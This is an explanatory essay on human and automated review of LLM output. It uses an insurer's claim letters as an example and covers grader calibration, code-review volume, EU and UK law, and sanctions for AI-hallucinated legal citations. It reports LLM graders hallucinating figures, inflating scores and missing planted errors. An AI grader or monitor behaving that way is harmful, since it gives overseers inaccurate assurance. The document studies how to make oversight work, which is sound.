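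The company reviewed more than twice as many pull requests as before, even though the share it reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, because the total grew to 3.1 times its earlier level. But the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times its earlier level, so each had about twice as many pull requests to handle. The typical reviewer still commented on about three a month and approved roughly twice as many as before without comment. A silent approval isn't necessarily careless, since good code may need no comment, but the record doesn't show whether the reviewer read the code.

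AI-written changes were about as likely to get a human review as other changes of similar size by the same author in the same month. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), which covers 54,000 to 162,000 merged pull requests per quarter, has a similar result. The review rate was typically 8.1 percentage points lower for AI pull requests than for others, but the gap disappeared once the researchers weighted the results by contributor. Reviewers therefore don't seem to be singling out AI-written code for less attention. The volume of code is a more likely explanation for the gap.

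The company's code didn't become obviously worse. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly. After an AI-written change, developers were no more likely to follow up with a bug fix than with a new feature, once He and colleagues adjusted for how often each normally happens. The researchers see this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but acknowledge that these measures don't capture undiscovered defects or code that will be hard to maintain. The review figures also come from a single company over time, with no comparison to a similar company without such a target.

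He and colleagues advise companies to plan for review as carefully as for production, by setting targets for how much people review and how thoroughly, deciding in advance which changes may skip human review, and tracking what nobody reads. The same applies to letters. If the insurer tripled its output but hired only 50% more clerks, a clerk who used to have one minute per letter would have 30 seconds.

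*Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* likewise concludes that people should review selectively, because constant manual checking is expensive and tiring. An automated grader, usually another LLM, can read everything else. The insurer then has to find out how far to trust the grader.

### Calibrating an automated grader

Suppose the grader reads all 10,000 letters and flags 3 per cent of them as seriously wrong. The insurer can't report 3 per cent as its error rate, because some flags will be false alarms and the grader will miss some errors. So handlers also grade 300 of the letters, chosen at random, without seeing the grader's verdicts. They flag 3 letters, and the grader flagged 9 of the same 300. On this sample, the grader's rate is 2 percentage points too high.

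The insurer can apply that difference to the grader's overall figure:

estimated error rate = grader's average over all letters + average of (human verdict − grader's verdict) on the random sample.

Each verdict counts as 1 if the letter is faulty and 0 if it is not. Here the estimate is

3% + (1% − 3%) = 1%.

This is prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues developed in *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) for scientists who have many predictions but few reliable measurements. For averages, it is a version of a method that survey statisticians already used. Its main attraction, as *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) explains, is that the estimate remains valid even if the predictions are poor. A grader that raises false alarms all month also raises them in the sample, so the correction removes their effect on the estimate, on average.

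A valid estimate can still be imprecise. Angelopoulos and colleagues give the 95 per cent confidence interval as

estimate ± 1.96 × √(V₁ ÷ n + V₂ ÷ N),

where V₁ is the variance of the difference between the grader's and the handlers' verdicts, n is the number of letters both judged, V₂ is the variance of the grader's verdicts, and N is the number of letters the grader read. Suppose the handlers' 3 faulty letters are all among the grader's 9, so they disagree on 6 letters out of 300. V₁ is then about 0.0196 and V₂ about 0.0291, which gives 1 per cent plus or minus 1.6 percentage points.

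The handlers' 300 verdicts alone give 1 per cent plus or minus 1.1 points, so adding the grader made the estimate less precise. Both intervals extend below zero because the formula is crude when errors are this rare, but their widths can still be fairly compared. When errors are rare, this basic correction narrows the interval only if the number of letters on which the grader and the handlers disagree is smaller than the number of faulty letters. If they disagreed on 1 letter out of 300, the interval would shrink to about plus or minus 0.7 points.

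A refinement gives the grader's verdicts less weight when they are less reliable. Suppose the random 300 included 12 letters the grader had flagged, and the handlers found 4 faulty letters, or 1.33 per cent. The sample is probably worse than average, since the grader flagged 4 per cent of it but only 3 per cent of all letters. The basic correction therefore subtracts one percentage point from the handlers' figure, giving 0.33 per cent. If the grader's verdicts have a weight of one third, the correction subtracts only a third of a point, giving 1 per cent.

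Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, uses weights of this kind and gives a formula for how much a grader is worth:

effective sample = n ÷ (1 − ρ² × (1 − n ÷ N)).

Here ρ is the correlation between the grader's verdicts and the human verdicts. In the insurer's original sample, ρ² is about 0.33, so 300 human verdicts plus the grader give about as precise an estimate as 440 human verdicts alone. At ten minutes a letter, this saves the handlers more than 20 hours of reading. Arawjo recommends aiming for a ρ² of at least 0.4 and considers a grader with less than 0.2 too poor to use.

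Arawjo also requires that people grade letters chosen at random and that the insurer not use those letters to improve the grader. Even adjusting the grader's prompt after noticing a few disagreements counts as cheating, because the grader will then look better on those letters than on the rest. Arawjo recommends at least 30 letters for each group in a comparison, but this is far too few for the insurer's purpose. If 1 per cent of letters are faulty, a sample of 30 will contain no faulty ones about three-quarters of the time.

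The correction can be necessary even when agreement is high. In one demonstration, Arawjo used 860 real student essays on four topics. Trained raters had given the topics almost identical average scores. Six LLMs graded the essays, and their average score agreed well with the raters on a random sample of 30 essays per topic (kappa = 0.66). But the LLM scores differed significantly between topics (p = 0.0002), because the LLMs rated one topic slightly too high and another slightly too low. After the correction, the difference was no longer significant (p = 0.31).

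The insurer would face the same risk when choosing between two models. If the grader gives long letters higher scores because of their length, it will tend to rate the wordier model higher, and having it grade more letters will only make the wrong result look more certain. Handlers would need to grade a random sample from each model so that the insurer could correct the two error rates separately.

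*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) shows that, for pass/fail verdicts, the basic correction is right on average at any sample size. But the correction can only align the grader with the people who graded the sample, so the insurer still has to allow for the errors those people miss.

### Using the grader as a filter

The insurer can also use a grader to decide which letters people read before the letters go out. Suppose another grader flags 500 letters that contain 80 of the 100 errors. Reviewers who catch 70 per cent of the errors they see will stop 56 of them and miss 24. The other 20 are in letters that the grader passed, so 44 errors reach customers. Reading all 1,000 refusals instead would leave 58 errors and take twice as long.

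The reviewers may do better than 70 per cent. About one in six flagged letters has a serious error, compared with one in 100 overall, so staying alert is easier.

Flagging more letters usually brings diminishing returns. If a more sensitive setting flagged 1,000 letters containing 90 of the errors, reviewers would read 500 more letters to stop 7 more errors. At five minutes a letter, that is about six hours of reading for each additional error stopped. This might be worthwhile for wrongful refusals, but not for misspelt street names.

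As with other triggers, the insurer still needs to sample the unflagged letters at random. These 9,500 letters contain only 20 errors, so a sample of 300 a month would include seven or eight errors over a year.

Letting a program rewrite every flagged letter without reviewers could increase the number of faulty letters, because 420 of the 500 flagged letters are good. If the program corrected all 80 errors but spoiled one in five of the good ones, it would introduce 84 new errors, and customers would receive 104 faulty letters instead of 100. These figures are invented, but *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), a study of automated graders on seven public collections of text, warns that when a grader raises many false alarms and a system acts on them automatically, the result can be worse than doing nothing. Its experiments with repeated rounds of revision suggest that the harm grows as people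 hand over more of the process. It recommends checking repairs with something outside the loop between the grader and the model.

### What automated graders miss

*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* found that graders miss defects when the material they read leaves out the facts that would reveal them. If the insurer's grader is given only the letter, it can judge whether the refusal is polite and consistent, but not whether a pipe burst. It needs the claim file and the policy, just as a clerk does.

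Even with the right documents, a grading model may share the weaknesses of the model that wrote the text. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) warns that a GPT model grading medical text by another GPT model may give high scores to text with errors that neither can recognise. The insurer would then see fewer flags and might conclude that its letters had improved. Using a grader from another model family reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. The same review notes that graders can hallucinate, by misdescribing the text they are grading or inventing flaws in it.

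In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, Alharbi (2026) measured how many errors LLM reviewers find in scientific papers. Alharbi took 165 submissions to a major machine-learning conference and planted 145 errors in 55 of them. One error changed a reported speed-up from 2.25 times to 2.5 times in one place and left the correct figure elsewhere. Others reversed a conclusion or misdescribed a chart. Each paper still contained the evidence needed to find its errors.

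Two models, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large-124B, reviewed the papers. They found 12.1 per cent of the errors when asked only for a review, and 22.2 per cent when also told to check claims against the results, tables and figures.

Working from the text alone, Pixtral-Large found 36 per cent of the contradictory numbers and Qwen found 1 per cent. Neither found any reversed trends with the ordinary request. Including the figures raised the scores the models gave the papers and lowered the share of errors they found. Half of the reviews written from the text alone described figures the models had never seen.

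The models' scores were also a poor guide to quality. Human reviewers' scores averaged 3.4 out of 10 for papers clearly below the conference's standard and 6.8 for clearly good ones. The models' averages were between 7.0 and 8.1 for every group of papers. An insurer that saw only such scores would think nearly all its letters were fairly good.

Alharbi concludes that current LLMs can suggest comments under human oversight but are unsuitable for scoring or screening papers. The study covered only two older open-weight models and one conference, which is too little to support such a broad conclusion, since stronger models may find many more errors. People did not review the versions with planted errors, so the study can't show that people would have done better. Another LLM decided whether each review had found an error, and a human check of 63 of its decisions confirmed 92.1 per cent of them.

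The insurer should therefore test its own grader the way it tests its clerks, by planting errors of each type. If the grader catches 95 per cent of missing appeal instructions but only 40 per cent of wrong exclusions, clerks could spend their time on exclusions.

### Moving experts upstream

A more radical response to the volume problem is to stop using experts mainly as reviewers. *ProofAgent Harness* (Bousetouane, 2026) proposes an arrangement called Human-on-the-Bridge for testing AI agents before release. Experts decide what to test and how to score it, and software runs the tests. *Human-on-the-Bridge* (2026), a paper devoted to the idea, says that experts become "authors of standing evaluation policy".

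At the insurer, a claims handler might spend a week describing which exclusions are easy to confuse, what a correct refusal must contain, and how customers try to get round the rules. An LLM would then play a series of customers. One might claim that an employee had already promised to pay, then bring it up again several messages later. Others could have burst pipes and incomplete paperwork.

After each conversation, three LLM jurors score the system from 0 to 10 on qualities such as safety and following instructions. One juror is strict, one is lenient, and one looks for hidden faults. They have to point to the messages that support their scores. If their scores are too far apart, they can read one another's reasons and score again. The final score is normally the median, with a confidence figure of

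1 − (highest score − lowest score) ÷ 10.

Scores of 8, 7 and 3 give a final score of 7 with a confidence of 0.5. People review only selected cases, such as serious failures and continuing disagreements. The software also warns them when all the scores are suspiciously high and similar. The insurer can repeat the tests for every new version without taking up another week of the handler's time.

This makes good use of scarce experts, but it gives up several things that reviewers provide. Nobody reads individual letters before they go out, so a system that passes the tests can still send letter 4,217. The insurer could keep its gate for refusals, and Bousetouane wants people to check sensitive cases. But if the insurer replaced the gate with the tests, it would lose its last chance to stop an error.

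The confidence figure also measures only agreement, and jurors that run on the same LLM may well make the same mistakes, even if their prompts give them different personalities. The insurer would still need people to grade a random sample of the conversations to find out how often the jurors are wrong.

There is little evidence yet that the approach works as well as expert review. The experiments were designed to examine whether the tests distinguish between different agents and qualities and whether a small model can run them usefully, not whether the scores match those of human experts. Bousetouane is affiliated with ProofAgent.ai, the company behind the software.

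Experts who only write tests also stop seeing real outputs. People discover that their criteria are incomplete by reading outputs, as the developers who used EvalGen did. The insurer's handlers could write tests four days a week and read real letters on the fifth.

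## What the law requires of a human reviewer

If the insurer moved all its claims handlers to writing tests, customers would receive refusals that no person had read. That could change a refusal's legal status in the European Union and the United Kingdom, where data protection law distinguishes decisions a person has really considered from those a machine has made alone. The EU's AI Act adds duties for certain systems, and lawyers have older duties to check whatever they sign.

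### The EU AI Act

The AI Act's oversight duties cover only high-risk systems. These are mainly systems for the uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and AI built into products that other EU safety laws cover. The insurance uses listed are risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance. A model that drafts letters about home insurance claims is therefore probably not high-risk, and neither are most everyday uses of an LLM.

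The duties also don't apply yet. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* reports that an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026. It postponed the rules for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026). The rules for AI in regulated products will apply from 2 August 2028, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*.

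Article 14 sets requirements for providers, the companies that develop AI systems or put them on the market. The text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page requires them to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively, and lists five things an overseer must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". The right-hand column shows what each could mean if the article applied to the insurer's letters.

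| What the overseer must be able to do | At the insurer |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limits, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly | The handler knows that the model tends to confuse burst pipes with floods |
| Remain aware of automation bias | She knows that she may accept a refusal because the model wrote it |
| Interpret the output correctly | She knows that a confidence score is the model's own estimate |
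| Disregard, override or reverse the output | She replaces a refusal with an offer of £1,420 |
| Intervene in the system or stop it | She can halt the whole mailing |

Article 14 doesn't specify how many outputs the overseer must read or how many errors she must catch. A clerk could have all five abilities and still approve 10,000 letters without checking them. A regulator might decide that such a system can't be "effectively overseen", but the article provides no measure for this.

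The rule is stricter for remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it, although the law can waive this for police and border control.

The AI Act is unusual in mentioning automation bias, because legislators rarely write psychological concepts into law. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the duty to make overseers aware of the bias is hard to enforce. It also argues that focusing on providers does too little about the design and working conditions that cause the bias. For example, a clerk whose employer allows one minute per letter won't have time to open the claim file, even if the model's developer has warned her about automation bias.

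Article 26 requires deployers, the organisations that use the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary “competence, training and authority” and to give them the necessary support (European Commission, *Article 26*). The article doesn't define “support”, which could reasonably include enough time, and it leaves deployers free to organise the work.

Deployers must also monitor the system, suspend its use if they have reason to think it may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, and normally keep its automatic logs for at least six months. Financial institutions keep these logs under their sector's documentation rules. The insurer would still need its own record of reviewers' verdicts, because a log can show what the model produced without showing whether anyone read it.

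### Article 22 of the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, applies to the insurer whether or not its model is high-risk. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision “based solely on automated processing” if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions apply to decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent.

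Refusing a customer £1,420 for water damage may well be significant enough. If a handler decides the claim and the model only writes the letter, the decision isn't solely automated. If the outcome comes from the model's draft, whether the decision is solely automated depends on what the handler does with the draft.

In 2018, European regulators rejected a literal reading of "solely", under which a company could avoid the rule by having someone click a button. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* quotes their guidance, which requires oversight to be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture". The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant information.

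In 2019, the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), explained how a company might recognise a token reviewer. According to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision-making* (2019), the warning sign is that reviewers routinely agree with the system and can't show that they have genuinely assessed its outputs. Both conditions matter, because even a perfect reviewer would agree with the model about nearly every letter. She would need evidence that her review was real, such as a note of the invoice she compared with the letter.

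In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice applied Article 22 of the GDPR to a case in which a human formally made the final decision. A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor credit score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and that the bank made the decision. The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Under SCHUFA's argument, customers would have had little protection, because the score wouldn't have counted as a decision and the bank's decision wouldn't have counted as solely automated.

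Suppose the insurer buys fraud scores from another company, and its handlers refuse nearly every claim with a high score. After SCHUFA, those scores may count as the decisions, even if a handler signs every refusal. The Court didn't say exactly how much reliance is too much. It also ruled on a score rather than a drafted letter, so applying its reasoning to LLM drafts is plausible but goes beyond the case.

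### The UK's “meaningful human involvement” test

The UK kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of that version with Articles 22A to 22D, which took effect on 5 February 2026, as Erskine-Fox explains in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*. A decision now counts as solely automated “if there is no meaningful human involvement” in taking it.

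The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) gives draft guidance on what makes human involvement meaningful. The reviewer should assess the decision while there is still time to change it, and have the discretion and authority to do so. She should understand the system's logic, limits and risks, and consider the information behind the decision. The organisation should record how she was involved.

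These criteria apply to every decision the organisation makes about a person. The guidance says “ad hoc spot-checking isn't sufficient”, because some decisions won't be checked and so will have no meaningful human involvement.

The same reasoning excludes planned sampling, although the guidance doesn't mention it. Claims handlers who grade 300 random letters out of 10,000 may estimate the error rate very well, but no human has been involved in the other 9,700. The clerk who reads 50 of the day's letters and signs off on the whole batch also doesn't meet the test for the letters she hasn't read.

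The insurer doesn't need a person to read all 10,000 letters, because the rules cover only significant decisions, and an acknowledgement that a claim has arrived isn't one. If the insurer's handlers properly read all 1,000 refusals before sending them, they would review most of the significant decisions, along with 60 of the 100 errors. A payment that is far too low might also be significant, so reviewing only the refusals may not be enough.

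A company that fails the test isn't necessarily breaking the law. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO Consults on Draft Automated Decision-Making Guidance* quotes the ICO's description of the change as one from “a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards”. The insurer could let the model refuse some claims on its own if it told customers about the decision and let them respond, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The rules are tighter for sensitive data such as health records, so a letter about a broken leg may still need human review.

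The guidance could still change. The consultation on it closed on 29 May 2026, and the ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) states that it will inform a statutory code of practice. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) refers to evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

### What a lawyer's signature means

Professional rules can require review even where no AI or data protection law does. A lawyer who signs a filing in a US federal court certifies under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure that he has made reasonable enquiries and that the law supports his arguments. This applies whether he, a junior colleague or an LLM wrote the text.

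National Law Review's *From Hallucination to Sanctions* (2026) describes how a defence lawyer in *Flycatcher v. Affable*, a New York trademark case, filed a brief in June 2025 that cited 60 cases, 14 of which didn't exist. By his own account, he had found cases through an internet search and put the brief through three rounds of AI review. He never checked the citations himself.

When Judge Failla ordered him to explain, his response contained another false citation. He then submitted a proposed reply brief with another invented case. In February 2026 she found that he had acted in bad faith and entered a default judgment against his client, who lost without a decision on the merits. In October she ordered the lawyer to pay $38,877.59 to the attorney who had reported the problem.

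If the lawyer had looked up ten of the 60 citations at random, he would have had about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one invented case. But even if all ten had been real, he would still have had to read all 60, because Failla held that citing a case without reading it is enough to violate Rule 11.

Some lawyers who file invented cases receive lighter penalties. In March 2026 a federal appeals court only admonished a lawyer whose brief cited two such cases, because the error was unintentional, he apologised, and the citations supported an undisputed legal standard. Greenberg Traurig's *Seventh Circuit Addresses Counsel’s Obligations When AI‑Generated Hallucinations Appear* (2026) reports that the court also criticised the opposing lawyers, to a lesser degree, for missing the errors.

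Responsibility can also fall on someone who had little chance to review the work. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* describes a Delaware case in which a local lawyer received a brief at the last minute and took responsibility for its false citations. The judge found that all three lawyers had broken professional rules, but sanctioned only the other two. Holding the signatory responsible gives lawyers a strong reason to check their filings, but doesn't ensure that they have enough time to do so.

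### Green's case against oversight rules

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* argues that laws requiring human oversight can do more harm than good. Green examined 41 policy documents on government use of algorithms. Twenty restricted solely automated decisions, 14 emphasised human discretion, and seven required meaningful human input, though none of those seven defined “meaningful” precisely.

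Green first objects that most evidence suggests people can't do what these policies expect. They often accept wrong recommendations and override correct ones. Explanations of an algorithm's output can make people trust it more when it is wrong.

The second objection is that ineffective oversight makes flawed systems look safe. In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges use a risk score called COMPAS in sentencing, as long as they used their own discretion and the score didn't determine the sentence. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the lower court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this contradictory because there is no reason to use a score that never changes a sentence, and if the score does change one, the judge's discretion can't remove the court's concerns about its accuracy.

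Oversight rules also make it easier to blame whoever was closest to the mistake. After facial recognition software wrongly matched a Black man in Detroit and police arrested him, the software's suppliers and the police chief blamed the investigators, even though the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. The investigators could have been more careful, but the chief and the suppliers had put the system into use. At the insurer, a manager could blame the clerk for approving letter 4,217, even though the manager gave her 10,000 letters to read.

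Green proposes that institutions should have to prove that oversight works before they use a system. A public agency would have to justify in writing why an algorithm is suitable for the decision. If people are to oversee the algorithm, the agency would run experiments to test how well they do it, ideally first with members of the public and then with the officials who will do the job. The public or an elected body would have to approve the agency's report before the agency could use the system, and the agency would keep monitoring how people used it.

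The insurer could similarly test its clerks with planted errors before a new model writes to any customers. If the clerks caught only 11 of 25 missing appeal instructions, the insurer would have to improve the model or the review before launch. Article 14 requires that people can oversee a system effectively, but doesn't specify a test like this. Mitchell and colleagues have a similar complaint that governance frameworks describe an overseer's tasks but barely address whether she can realistically do them.

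Green's evidence comes mainly from risk scores and other predictions. People may be better at checking some LLM outputs, because a clerk can compare a sum with an invoice, while a judge has no way to look up whether a defendant will commit another crime. That is a reason to test reviewers on the actual task, as Green's proposal would require. The proposal is also written for public agencies, and a private insurer has no obvious equivalent of approval by a city council.

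### Accountability and the right to challenge a decision

Human review can be worthwhile even when it doesn't reduce the error rate. Crootof and colleagues agree with Green that lawmakers too often respond to an algorithm's weaknesses by simply adding a human. But a reviewer can also explain a decision, answer for it or treat the customer with respect, so a low detection rate doesn't by itself show that the reviewer serves no purpose.

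The customer with the burst pipe may care less about the insurer's error rate than about getting someone to listen. She can tell a handler where the water came from and send the plumber's invoice, which the model may never have seen. A handler who catches few errors when reading letters in bulk could still correct this one, because the customer has told her where to look.

In guidance on the GDPR's right to human intervention, the ICO quotes the European regulators' requirement that the reviewer have "the appropriate authority and capability to change the decision". An agent who can only relay a refusal by phone does not meet this requirement.

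Green objects that a right to human intervention makes people seek help after the decision has harmed them. Many don't know how to ask for it, and the remedy can be slow. The customer may also believe what the letter says about floods and never complain. The right to challenge a refusal is therefore a poor substitute for preventing wrongful refusals, but it is still necessary because no review will prevent them all.

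Green doesn't want to abolish human oversight, so the two positions are compatible. If the insurer keeps people to catch errors, it should measure how many they catch. If it keeps them so that customers can challenge decisions, it should track how many customers ask for a review, how long they wait and how often the handler changes the result. If only three of the 1,000 customers it refuses each month ask for a review, the insurer should check whether its letters explain how to request one.
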